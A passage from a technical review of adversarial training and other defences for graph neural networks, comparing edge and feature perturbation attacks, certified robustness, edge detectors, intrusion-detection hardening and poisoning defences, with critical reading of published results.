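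These results probably overstate the method's benefit. An ordinary GCN kept 57.0% accuracy on Cora-ML under PR-BCD at 25%, compared with 38.0% in the tests by Gosch and colleagues, and it also did better on the other four networks, so the test attacks may have been weaker. Several clean accuracies have a spread of exactly zero over ten runs, which suggests that those runs repeated the attack on one trained model rather than training ten models. If so, the spreads leave out the variation between training runs.

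The gain in clean accuracy also depends on the baseline. In a separate comparison on Citeseer, AT-GSE raises accuracy by 12.9 points, from 63.6% to 76.5%. But an ordinary GPRGNN scored 74.4% in the main comparison, and the gain over that score is only 2.1 points. The 63.6% baseline matches a score from a test without self-training.

RndGSE, the simplest version of the method, generates random graphs within the edge budget and trains on the one with the highest energy, without trying to raise the model's error. On Cora, GPRGNN trained this way kept 73.3% accuracy under the LR-BCD attack and 70.3% under PR-BCD, both higher than with earlier adversarial training. On Citeseer, it kept 65.1% under LR-BCD, slightly lower than with earlier adversarial training, and 71.6% under PR-BCD, almost 9 points higher.

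If the result holds up against stronger attacks, training graphs don't have to be the most damaging ones. It is less clear that energy is the right way to choose them. A control that picked one of the random graphs while ignoring energy would separate the effect of selecting by energy from the effect of random edge changes.

### Does diversity explain the gains?

Wu and colleagues explain adversarial training more broadly, as essentially a way to make the patterns in the training graph more diverse. If they are right, a varied set of moderately harmful graphs might be better than many versions of the same strong attack.

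Their main test used artificial graphs made up of communities, which are groups of closely linked nodes. In the most regular graph, every edge stayed within a community. In the others, between 2% and 10% of each node's edges led to other communities. They attacked each graph, trained a GCN on the result and measured its accuracy, so this was again a test of poisoning. The table gives some of the results in per cent:

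| Attack | 0% outside edges | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9 | 75.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Mettack, 10% of edges | 70.5 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 77.1 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Nettack, 2 changes per target | 50.1 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Nettack, 4 changes per target | 14.7 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 93.2 | 79.8 | 71.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is lowest on the most regular graph and mostly peaks at 6%. The peak under Mettack is suspicious because accuracy at 6% is about 13 points higher than at 4% or 8%, and a gradual increase in diversity should not produce such an isolated jump. The attack also appears to have raised accuracy at 6%, from 76.4% to 77.1%.

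The Nettack results are even stranger: with 6%, 8% or 10% outside edges, the GCN did much better after four changes per target than after two. An attacker allowed four changes could make only the same two, so a larger budget shouldn't help the defender. Greater diversity can't explain the reversal, but a weak search, different targets or a mistake in the data could.

Even without the odd values, the experiment does little to support the claim about robustness. The most regular graph had the lowest accuracy before the attack, but Mettack lowered it by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 points at 2% and 12 to 13 points at 4%, 8% and 10%. Some mixing between communities seems to help a GCN classify nodes in general, which is different from helping it withstand attacks.

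The experiment also varies the diversity of the original graph, not of the adversarial examples. A direct test would train the same model on the same number of attacked graphs, with the same attack budget and similar damage, and vary only how much their edge changes overlap. Diversity alone is evidently not enough. RndGSE fits the diversity hypothesis because random graphs differ from one another, but random edge deletion also produces varied graphs, and Wang and colleagues found it the weakest defence they compared.

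*AdvSynGNN* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why diversity might matter. It trains a generator to alter graphs and argues that sufficiently varied alterations encourage the model to spread its internal representations of nodes more evenly. This mechanism is separate from making the model less sensitive to changed edges. The alterations must still keep labels valid, because completely random rewiring would be extremely varied but would leave the edges with almost no information about a node's class.

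### Examples made from another model

In the usual training loop, each attack uses the current model, so the source of the examples isn't a separate choice. It becomes one when a developer generates a fixed set in advance. Wu and colleagues measured how well attacks made on one model, the source, harm another, the target. Their transfer rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under the transferred attack} - \text{accuracy under the target's own attack}}{\text{accuracy under the target's own attack}}$$

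If a model has 60% accuracy under an attack made for it and 66% under a transferred attack, the rate is 0.10. A lower rate means the attack transfers better, and a negative rate means the transferred attack lowers the model's accuracy more than the attack made for it.

When Mettack changed 5% of the edges, attacks made on GAT transferred best, while those made on other architectures generally transferred poorly. GCN was easy to harm with transferred attacks, and GAT and APPNP were the hardest to harm. Attacks made on a two-layer GCN harmed three- and four-layer GCNs more than attacks made on those deeper models did, but attacks made on the deeper models were less effective against the shallower ones.

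The negative rates show that the search on the deeper GCNs missed graphs that would have done more damage. A developer who wants harmful examples for a deep model may therefore find better ones by attacking a shallow model too. Wu and colleagues used the transferred graphs to measure harm and didn't compare defences trained on them, so it's an open question whether these graphs also make better training data.

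## Can cheaper perturbations or other defences do as well?

Adversarial training with a 20-step edge attack takes 21 forward and 21 backward passes per weight update, not counting validation. Methods that change features or hidden layers rather than edges need only one to three of each, but most of their published gains are in clean accuracy. Defences that delete suspicious edges or give them less weight do better against edge attacks, but their gains often shrink once the attacker takes the defence into account. The main comparisons leave out adversarially trained models, so it's hard to say which approach is best.

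### Changing features instead of edges

GraphAT, the 2019 method of Feng and colleagues, finds a harmful change to each node's features from a single gradient. If $N_i$ is the set of node i's neighbours and D measures the difference between two predictions, the change is

$$r_i = \epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{x_i} \sum_{j \in N_i} D\left(f(x_i), f(x_j)\right)$$

Here ε limits the size of the feature change, not the number of edges. GraphAT adds a term to the training loss, $\beta \sum_i \sum_{j \in N_i} D(f(x_i + r_i), f(x_j))$, which pulls each altered node's prediction back towards those of its neighbours. It needs one extra backward pass to find the changes and one extra forward pass to compute this term, so each update takes two forward and two backward passes.

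GraphAT raised a GCN's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer and from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora. Feng and colleagues tested robustness only against the kind of feature changes used in training, not against edge attacks. These feature changes reduced the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 21.1% of its clean value on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, compared with 4.1% and 1.6% after GraphAT.

Virtual adversarial training is a related technique that uses the feature change that most alters a node's prediction. It needs no label, but it has to start from a small random change because the gradient at the current features is zero. On a graph, changes to neighbouring nodes interfere with each other. Deng, Dong and Zhu addressed this in 2019 with BVAT, which either perturbs a sample of nodes that are far apart or optimizes the changes to all nodes together. The sampled version takes about two passes per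 update, and the joint version takes more because it repeats the search. BVAT's reported gains are in clean accuracy.

FLAG, which Kong, Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes several steps but reuses their gradients. Starting from a small random change $\delta_0$, it repeats

$$\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(X + \delta_{t-1}), y)\right)$$

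usually three times. Each backward pass also gives the gradient for the weights. FLAG averages these weight gradients and makes one update at the end, so M steps take M passes instead of M + 1. Its purpose is mainly to improve clean accuracy.

Training on feature changes may even work against robustness to false edges. In the averaging example, suppose an attacker lowers a node's own score from +1 to −1 while its neighbours stay at +1. With a weight of w on the node's own score, the result is

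$$-w + (1-w) = 1 - 2w$$

which is positive only if w is below 0.5. Two false edges to nodes at −4 require w to exceed 0.6, so no weight can withstand both attacks. GraphAT's extra term creates a similar problem. It rewards agreement with neighbours, which is what an attacker exploits by adding a false one. This is an argument from a toy model, but it is a good reason not to treat robustness to feature changes as evidence of robustness to edge changes.

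### Random deletions and hidden layers

Random edge dropping requires the least computation, with one forward and one backward pass per update. Its gains against edge attacks in the 2018 tests were about a point or less. In the 2025 experiments by Yang and colleagues, it raised a GCN's clean accuracy by 0.5 points on Cora, 1.8 on Citeseer and 0.3 on PubMed.

Their own method, PerturbEmbedding, adds a change of limited size to the hidden numbers:

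$$H^{(l)} \leftarrow H^{(l)} + \Delta_H$$

The change is either random noise or the output of a small generator network that learns to produce harmful changes. Training runs in cycles of T steps. The first T − 1 steps update the GNN and the last updates the generator. With T = 5, each cycle takes five passes for four GNN updates, or 1.25 passes per update. The published algorithm has both networks lower the loss, although the stated objective requires the generator to raise it.

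The method is meant for every hidden layer, but in the GCN and GAT experiments Yang and colleagues perturbed only the output of the first. The next table gives the GCN's clean accuracy in per cent. For PerturbEmbedding, it uses whichever version did better on each dataset, random or generated:

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.3 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
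| Xu and colleagues' edge attacks | 87.8 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 39.0 |
| FLAG | 87.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| PerturbEmbedding | 88.1 | 78.6 | 88.0 | 56.5 |

PerturbEmbedding gains at most about two points on the citation networks, and choosing its better version after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favour. The 5.8-point gain on Squirrel is more substantial. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, random noise did better in 11 and generated changes did better in 10. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from adding any noise rather than from finding the most harmful direction.

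Yang and colleagues also attacked 5% of the edges with Metattack and PGD and report better robustness, but they give these results only in charts. Their evidence is still more relevant than GraphAT's because the attacks changed edges. The tests don't show how PerturbEmbedding compares with training on a full edge attack, since an attack designed for the trained model could do more harm.

| Method | Input it changes | Passes per weight update | Reported benefit |
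| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edge dropping | existing edges | 1 | clean accuracy, small gains against edge attacks |
| GraphAT | features | 2 | clean accuracy, robustness to feature changes |
| BVAT | features | about 2, or more | clean accuracy |
| FLAG | features | usually 3 | clean accuracy |
| PerturbEmbedding with a generator | hidden layers | just over 1 | clean accuracy, some robustness to edge attacks |
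| PGD or LR-BCD training | edges | 21 | robustness to edge attacks, depending on the model and setting |

### Training against a bound

Another approach needs no adversarial examples. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) calculate an upper bound on the damage any permitted feature change could do, then train the model to keep that bound at a safe level. The attacker can flip only a limited number of binary features per node and overall.

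The calculation starts with the range of values that each hidden number could take. Sums and multiplications by fixed weights are easy to bound. The difficulty is the non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input z can lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the method lets the output h be any value that satisfies

$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq z, \qquad h \leq \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

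For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, the true output for an input of 0 is 0, but the relaxed problem allows any value up to 0.75. Allowing these extra values turns the search for the worst case into a linear programme. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a safe bound on the worst case. Training can therefore use a quick approximate solution to the dual instead of an exact one.

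The bound gives a guaranteed minimum for the margin, which is the true class's score minus another class's score. If this minimum is positive for every other class, no permitted change can flip the prediction. The training loss penalizes nodes whose guaranteed minimum is too small, and it includes unlabelled nodes by using the model's predictions as their labels.

This method lowers the largest error the bound allows, whereas adversarial training lowers the error an attack finds. The bound gives a guarantee, but it may include combinations of hidden values that no attacker could produce, so the model can waste capacity defending against impossible attacks. Zügner and Günnemann found that the method made GCNs considerably more robust with little effect on accuracy.

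Their guarantee covers only feature changes. Edge changes are harder to bound because they alter the matrix that every GCN layer uses. With two layers, the effects of the edge changes are multiplied together, so the output isn't linear in those changes even without the non-linear function.

### A more robust average

Some defences change how the model combines neighbours. SoftMedian, from the same 2021 work as PR-BCD, gives less weight to neighbours that are far from the median of the group. If $\bar{x}$ is the median, taken separately for each of the d features, the weight of neighbour v is proportional to

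$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_v - \bar{x} \rVert}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where T controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. In the averaging example, the scores are +1, +1, +1 and −4, so the median is +1. With T = 1, each true score has a relative weight of 1 and the false one $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. The result is 0.99, whereas the ordinary average is −0.25.

A second false edge still leaves the median at +1, but with a third, false nodes make up half the group and the result becomes negative. SoftMedian can discount a single neighbour, unlike GPRGNN's coefficients. It also needs no attacks during training, although the model has to compute medians whenever it makes predictions.

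### Using attacked graphs to train a detector

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, use adversarial examples in a different way. Because training a classifier on attacked graphs can teach it wrong labels, their method, GOOD-AT, trains separate detectors to find the false edges:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and freeze its weights.
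2. Attack the graph with PGD.
3. Train a small network to distinguish the attack's edges from the original ones. For each edge, it receives the two nodes' features and the GCN's outputs for them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain between 5 and 20 detectors.
5. At test time, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then run the GCN on the remaining graph.

The method needs at most 20 attacked graphs, compared with up to 2,990 in a full run of Gosch and colleagues' training loop. But it can't restore true edges that an attacker has deleted, and the published version can't run on large graphs because PGD uses too much memory.

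Increasing the number of detectors from five to 20 raised accuracy from 73.4% to 76.8% when PGD changed 15% of Cora's edges. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.5% to 85.3%, so the additional detectors did not delete many useful edges, even though a flag from any one detector is enough to delete an edge.

Most of the tests were transductive, which favours GOOD-AT because its detectors learn the test nodes' clean edges as examples of genuine ones. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the test nodes removed during training. The table shows accuracy in per cent when PGD changed 10% of the edges:

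| Model | Cora | Citeseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 59.3 | 49.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Soft-Median | 67.2 | 62.3 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| GOOD-AT | 76.0 | 69.2 |

SVD-GCN simplifies the graph by keeping only its largest singular values. GOOD-AT leads the next best defence by about 6 points on Cora and 7 on Citeseer, so its advantage doesn't depend on having seen the test nodes. But the attack was computed against a GCN, and so were the attacks used to generate the detectors' training data. The comparison included no adversarially trained models.

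These figures are not directly comparable with GPRGNN's 70.0% after adversarial training on Cora. Li and colleagues measure the budget as a share of all edges, so 10% allows about 507 changes. Gosch and colleagues count only edges attached to the test nodes, so their 25% allows about 127. Even with fewer changes, the attack by Gosch and colleagues left an ordinary GCN with 47.9% accuracy, compared with 59.3% under the attack by Li and colleagues. The latter attack was probably less effective per edge, although Li and colleagues also used more labelled nodes and a differently tuned GCN, which may explain part of the gap.

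Li and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks in the transductive setting. One discards detectable edges after the gradient search, and the other penalizes them during it. At a budget of 15% on Cora, GOOD-AT's accuracy fell from 81.6% under ordinary PGD to 76.5% and 78.6%. An undefended GCN scored 66.4% under ordinary PGD. (The 81.6% disagrees with the 76.8% in the paper's test of 20 detectors, so differences of a few points need caution.)

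When every false edge escapes detection, GOOD-AT works much like an undefended GCN. Its 76.5% therefore suggests that the detectors forced the attacker to use less harmful edges. Li and colleagues hypothesise, without proof, that more damaging edges are generally easier to detect. The two attacks are a limited test of this. The one that discards edges afterwards does not search for harmful undetectable edges. The other does, but it did less damage, which suggests that its search was far from finding the worst case.

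### Leaving the model's weights alone

KCES, a defence from June 2025, requires no training of its own. It scores each edge by how much deleting it would change a measure of the graph's complexity, which is related to a bound on the GNN's test error. It then deletes the edges with the highest scores and passes the cleaned graph to any GNN. This avoids the attack loop used in adversarial training, but an attacker can also calculate the scores because the rule is fixed. A convincing test would restrict the attack to edges with low scores.

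A graph prompt is a small set of trainable numbers, such as a vector added to the nodes' features, that adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task. Adversarial prompts, proposed in January 2026, apply adversarial training to the prompt alone and keep the GNN's original weights frozen. This trains fewer values, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the passes per update, because gradients must still flow through the frozen model to reach the prompt. A vector shared by all nodes also can't reduce the influence of a single false edge, so this kind of prompt is less adaptable than a GNN with learnable neighbour weights.

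### What adaptive attacks reveal

Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences, each from a different category, so the weaknesses they found aren't limited to one type. Researchers now test new defences on their attacked graphs, with attack budgets of up to 15% of the edges.

Li and colleagues ran this test on Cora and summarized accuracy across all budgets in one number. It is 0 for a network that uses only the features and 1 for a model that always scores 100%. A GCN that lost no accuracy under attack would score 0.61. The table gives approximate scores for evasion attacks:

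| Model | Attack designed for a GCN | Attack designed for this model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| RobustGCN | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GRAND | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Soft-Median | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.37 |

GNNGuard is the best of these defences under the attack designed for a GCN, but it loses most of its advantage under an adaptive attack designed for GNNGuard. GRAND and Soft-Median keep more of their advantage under adaptive attacks designed for them. On Citeseer, no model in the table scores above 0.06 under the attack designed for it.

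GOOD-AT had the best overall result on Cora, scoring between 0.54 and 0.58 against all eight attacks in the collection, but none of those attacks was designed for it. This matters because SVD-GCN scored between 0.30 and 0.35 against the seven attacks designed for other models, but only 0.02 against the one designed for it. Doing well against the collection is therefore a minimum requirement, and a new defence still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

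### Training-based defences in the 2026 benchmark

The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues compares nine defences, three of which change the training. GRAND randomly removes node features, spreads the rest over several steps and trains the model to make consistent predictions across these random versions. GCORN keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how much they can amplify a change. NoisyGNN adds random noise to the hidden layers, much like the random version of PerturbEmbedding.

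None of the nine is adversarial training in the min-max sense. Ngo and colleagues excluded such methods because they need a clean graph, which a defender doesn't have under a poisoning attack. That reason doesn't apply to the evasion half of the benchmark, where the models train on a clean graph.

They tuned each model on clean validation data and used five data splits, with three runs per split and 50 targets per run. The table gives the average share of targets, in per cent, that seven evasion attacks flipped by changing one edge per target. Lower figures mean a better defence:

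| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| **GRAND** | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | over the time limit |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 |
| **GCORN** | 22.3 | 19.5 | over the time limit |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 |
| **NoisyGNN** | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 |
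| Undefended GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 |

Bold marks the training-based defences. On Cora and Citeseer, where all nine defences finished running, GRAND ranks second on average, GCORN sixth and NoisyGNN last. Ngo and colleagues also rank GRAND second overall, but GARNET does slightly better than GRAND when PubMed is included. GRAND drops further when attacks change five edges per target. Averaged over evasion and poisoning, these attacks succeeded on 40.9% of targets for GRAND, 34.9% for GCORN and 17.6% for GNNGuard, although GCORN's figure excludes PubMed.

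GRAND's good result at one edge may partly reflect attacks that were poorly matched to it. In 26 of 30 comparisons on the citation networks, the most successful attack on GRAND was a simple baseline that uses no gradients. It picks edges partly at random, but favours adding links to nodes with many edges and removing influential neighbours. The gradient attacks came from other models, so an attack that used GRAND's own gradients might have done more damage. GNNGuard's large lead may be overstated for the same reason, since an attack adapted to GNNGuard removed much of its advantage in the earlier test.

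Defences that change the architecture aren't always fast to train. GNNGuard took 1.9 seconds on Cora and 4.4 seconds on PubMed, but RUNG, which reduces the influence of edges between very different nodes, took 131 seconds on Cora and 71 minutes on PubMed. Among the training-based defences, NoisyGNN took about 2 seconds on PubMed, GRAND took 93 seconds and GCORN took 77 minutes.

The ranking also changes on networks where linked nodes often belong to different classes. On Squirrel, changing one edge made NoisyGNN misclassify 57.4% of its target nodes and GRAND 4.4%, compared with about 39% for an undefended GCN. On Chameleon, a similar Wikipedia network, GNNGuard's rate was zero because it had deleted every edge. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so this rate doesn't include the accuracy the model loses by ignoring the graph.

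## Do the gains hold against attacks not used in training?

The gains mostly hold when the new attack also changes edges and works much like the one used in training. On Citeseer, an adversarially trained GPRGNN lost only 2 to 3 points when the attack was switched between LR-BCD and PR-BCD. There is less evidence for less similar attacks, and most of it comes from attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

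### Swapping the two edge attacks

Gosch and colleagues tested every model against both attacks, regardless of which one it was trained on. The table gives GPRGNN's lead over an ordinary GCN on Citeseer, in percentage points, at a test budget of 25%. The GCN's accuracy was 45.3% under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD.

| GPRGNN's training | Lead under LR-BCD | Lead under PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- |
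| Ordinary | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Self-training | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Self-training and LR-BCD | 24.8 | 22.9 |
| Self-training and PR-BCD | 23.2 | 26.3 |

Most of each lead was there before the model saw an attacked graph. Subtracting the self-training row leaves the part that attacked graphs added, and this part suffers more from a mismatch. Under PR-BCD, it falls from 6.7 points to 3.3 if the model trained on LR-BCD instead. With standard errors of 4 to 5 points, Citeseer alone can't settle the matter, but the same subtraction works for the other small networks:

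| Dataset | LR-BCD training, LR-BCD test | LR-BCD training, PR-BCD test | PR-BCD training, LR-BCD test | PR-BCD training, PR-BCD test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 6.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Cora | 2.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Cora-ML | 8.9 | 5.9 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| PubMed | 12.9 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

PR-BCD training carries over to LR-BCD attacks better than LR-BCD training does to PR-BCD attacks. This makes sense because any graph LR-BCD can produce also satisfies PR-BCD's limits, whereas PR-BCD can rewire whole neighbourhoods, which LR-BCD training never includes. On Cora, LR-BCD training added almost no robustness to PR-BCD. On OGB-arXiv, GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD did worse under PR-BCD than GPRGNN with ordinary training.

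For a GCN on Citeseer, adversarial training produced little gain that could transfer to other attacks. Training on attacked graphs changed its accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.7 points across the four combinations.

### Two more edge attacks

Gosch and colleagues also attacked a PR-BCD-trained GPRGNN with PGD and with the simpler heuristic DICE. Accuracy on Citeseer at a 25% budget was as follows, in per cent:

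| Model | No attack | PGD | DICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GCN | 73.4 | 46.4 | 68.8 |
| Ordinary GPRGNN | 74.1 | 57.6 | 70.9 |
| Adversarially trained GPRGNN | 73.7 | 64.8 | 73.1 |

The 7.2-point gain under PGD includes the effect of self-training, because the comparison has no model with self-training alone. PGD is also hardly new to this model, since it differs from PR-BCD mainly in considering all node pairs at once.

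LR-BCD belongs to the same family as PR-BCD. When Gosch and colleagues removed LR-BCD's local budgets on Cora-ML, it did about as much damage as PR-BCD. The two attacks therefore differ much more in what they may change than in how they search.

DICE uses no gradients, so it is less like the attacks used in training, but it is weak. It lowered the ordinary GPRGNN's score by only 3.2 points, which left little for adversarial training to recover.

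### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers every attack within a stated size, including ones that nobody has invented. Gosch and colleagues used a method called sparse smoothing, which replaces one prediction with a vote over many randomly altered graphs:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each edge with a probability of 0.6 and adding an edge between each unconnected pair with a probability of 0.01.
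2. Run the model on the copy and record its prediction for every node.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times. The most common class becomes the smoothed prediction.
4. Calculate from the share of votes how many edge changes the prediction is sure to survive.

Suppose the attacker adds one edge. In noisy copies of the clean graph, that edge is absent 99% of the time. In noisy copies of the attacked graph, it is absent 60% of the time. Apart from this edge, the two sets of copies have the same distribution. In the worst case, the model votes for the right class only when the edge is absent. If the right class has a share p of the votes on the clean graph, with p no higher than 0.99, its share on the attacked graph is at least

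$$p \cdot \frac{0.60}{0.99}$$

This exceeds one half if p is above 0.825, so a node whose class gets more than 82.5% of the votes keeps that class whichever edge the attacker adds. By the same reasoning, the threshold is about 98.6% for two added edges, 99.0% for three and 99.9% for four. Deletions are easier to certify because the noise already removes most edges. Certifying a node against one deletion requires about 70% of the votes, and against five about 96%.

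A typical node in Citeseer has 3.5 edges. In a noisy copy, it keeps about 1.4 of them and gains about 21 false ones, so smoothing alone lowers an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%.

Certified accuracy counts the nodes that are both correctly classified and certified. The table gives it in per cent:

| Model | Citeseer: no changes | Citeseer: 3 added | Citeseer: 5 deleted | Cora: no changes | Cora: 3 added | Cora: 5 deleted |
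| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 30.9 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| GCN, LR-BCD | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GCN, PR-BCD | 42.5 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 44.6 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 37.7 | 40.9 |
| GPRGNN, LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| GPRGNN, PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
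| SoftMedian | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 64.7 |

GPRGNN improved by 25 to 37 points against three added edges and overtook SoftMedian, the defence that gives less weight to outlying neighbours. It also improved on Cora-ML. These gains again combine the effects of self-training and adversarial training, and no model in the certified results isolates the effect of adversarial training.

Adversarial training didn't always help the other models. On Cora, an adversarially trained GCN scored 1 to 3 points lower than an ordinary one when the attack added two or more edges, though it scored higher when the attack added only one. ChebNetII, the other model with learnable diffusion, gained on Citeseer but lost about 8 points on Cora against three added edges.

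A model can also be certified as robust because it doesn't use the graph. A network that uses only node features makes the same prediction on every noisy copy of the graph, so its predictions are certified against any number of edge changes. GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD comes close to this. On Cora, its certified accuracy falls only from 76.4% with no changes to 74.5% with four added edges, whereas the LR-BCD version's falls from 74.7% to 65.0%. This fits the earlier finding that PR-BCD training makes GPRGNN rely less on neighbouring nodes.

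The guarantee applies to the smoothed vote, not to a single run of the model, so getting it requires running the model on thousands of noisy graphs for each set of predictions. It is statistical, with a significance level of 5%. The figures in the table cover additions alone or deletions alone, but not three additions and five deletions together. They also don't cover changed features, new nodes or poisoned training data. The guarantee covers only a small budget, whereas an attack at ε = 25% on Citeseer makes about 90 changes in total, although it has to share them among some 211 test nodes.

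### Detecting intruders in a computer network

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the gains transfer to attacks that differ more from the training examples. It builds a graph from traffic records. Each node is an endpoint (an address and port), and each edge is a flow of data between two endpoints, with more than 30 features such as its duration and number of bytes. The model, E-GraphSAGE, classifies each edge as benign or malicious from the flow's own features and the traffic around it. It can handle endpoints that were absent during training.

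Galli and colleagues used traffic from five botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in the public CTU-13 dataset and eight kinds of attack on connected devices in the public TON-IoT dataset. They trained a separate detector for each of the 13 threats, with ten benign flows for every malicious one, and held back 20% of the data for testing.

Each hardened detector trained on clean traffic for 100 epochs. For the next 100, training also included altered copies of randomly chosen benign flows. Each copy kept the original flow's features and benign label but replaced both endpoints with ones that had very few connections, since these are structurally the most vulnerable. The intensity of the alterations started at 1 and rose by 1 every 20 epochs, up to 5.

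Galli and colleagues leave the unit of intensity unclear. The training set for Menti, one of the botnets, has about 22,600 benign flows. An intensity of 5 would add about 1,130 altered flows if it means 5% of that number, and about 113,000 if it means five times that number. They describe the intensities as low, which suggests that they mean percentages.

This training doesn't attack the current model, so it isn't adversarial training in the min-max sense. It is closer to adding random alterations of a fixed kind, which is why it needs so little computation.

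The tests used three attacks:

- Compromised machines open up to 20 benign connections to random targets.
- Compromised machines open up to 20 malicious connections to random targets.
- Up to 1,000 new endpoints appear and send benign traffic.

The first attack was generally the most damaging. The clearest result is for Menti, where the ordinary detector found all 565 malicious flows in the clean test data. When the attacker injected benign connections, the ordinary detector found an average of only 2.7% of them (about 15 flows), while the hardened detector found 92.6% (about 523).

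This was the best case. Galli and colleagues show the other detection rates only as curves. Detection also improved notably for two more botnets, Rbot and Murlo, and for denial-of-service and password attacks, though no hardened detector was perfect under attack. Malicious connections often became easier to detect as their number grew, because they formed a recognizable pattern. New endpoints had little effect until there were more than 100.

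Performance on clean traffic hardly changed. The average F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT. But some detectors raised more false alarms. For the Virut botnet, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 97.9% to 94.7%, and false alarms rose from roughly 130 to 340 among about 65,000 benign flows. The robustness results include only detection rates, so they don't show how many false alarms the hardened detectors raise under attack.

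These attacks were not adaptive. The assumed attacker knows that a GNN is in use but can't see its design, training data or predictions, and chooses targets at random. Many real intruders may be in that position. But an attacker who learned about the defence could try to exploit a change in the training data, where traffic between endpoints with few connections is now more often benign. Opening a new port creates such an endpoint, so an obvious next test is to route the malicious flows through new ports on both sides.

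### When the training graph is already corrupted

The models discussed so far were trained on trustworthy data. A poisoning attack alters the training graph itself, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adversarial training may then make matters worse. Adversarial training prepares a model for changes to the graph it is given. If that graph is poisoned, the perturbation set is centred on the poisoned graph, and the clean graph is at best one of the perturbed graphs in the set.

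The averaging example shows how this could happen. An unlabelled node at +1 has two true neighbours at +1, and poisoning has added a false one at −4. The average of all four values is −0.25, so the first model in self-training labels the node negative. Adversarial training then teaches the second model to keep this label under further edge changes. One possible change is removing the false edge, so the second model learns to label the node negative even when its neighbours are correct.

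Nobody has measured how often this occurs. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their tests, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take so much computation. Such an attack has to trace the effect of each changed edge through the whole training run. One of their attacks on an ordinary GCN traced it through 100 epochs. A full run of Gosch and colleagues' training loop has about 3,000 epochs and nearly 60,000 attack steps on the training graph, and the poisoner would have to trace through all of them again at every step of the search for edges to change.

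*Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (2019) introduces PA-GNN, which creates its adversarial examples from clean graphs in similar domains instead of from the poisoned graph. Because the false edges are added during training, they are known, and the model can learn to penalize them. Meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task, then transfers this ability to the poisoned graph. The method needs clean graphs that resemble the poisoned one.

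### When the labels are poisoned

An attacker can also corrupt some of the training labels without changing the graph. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes a defence called CoLAT, which trains on deliberately changed labels and uses the graph to decide which ones to change.

CoLAT trains a second GNN, the detector, to turn each node into a list of numbers $z_i$ of length 1. For neighbours i and j with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the detector's loss is

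$$\begin{cases} 1 - z_i \cdot z_j & \text{if } y_i = y_j \\ \max(0,\ z_i \cdot z_j - \gamma) & \text{if } y_i \neq y_j \end{cases}$$

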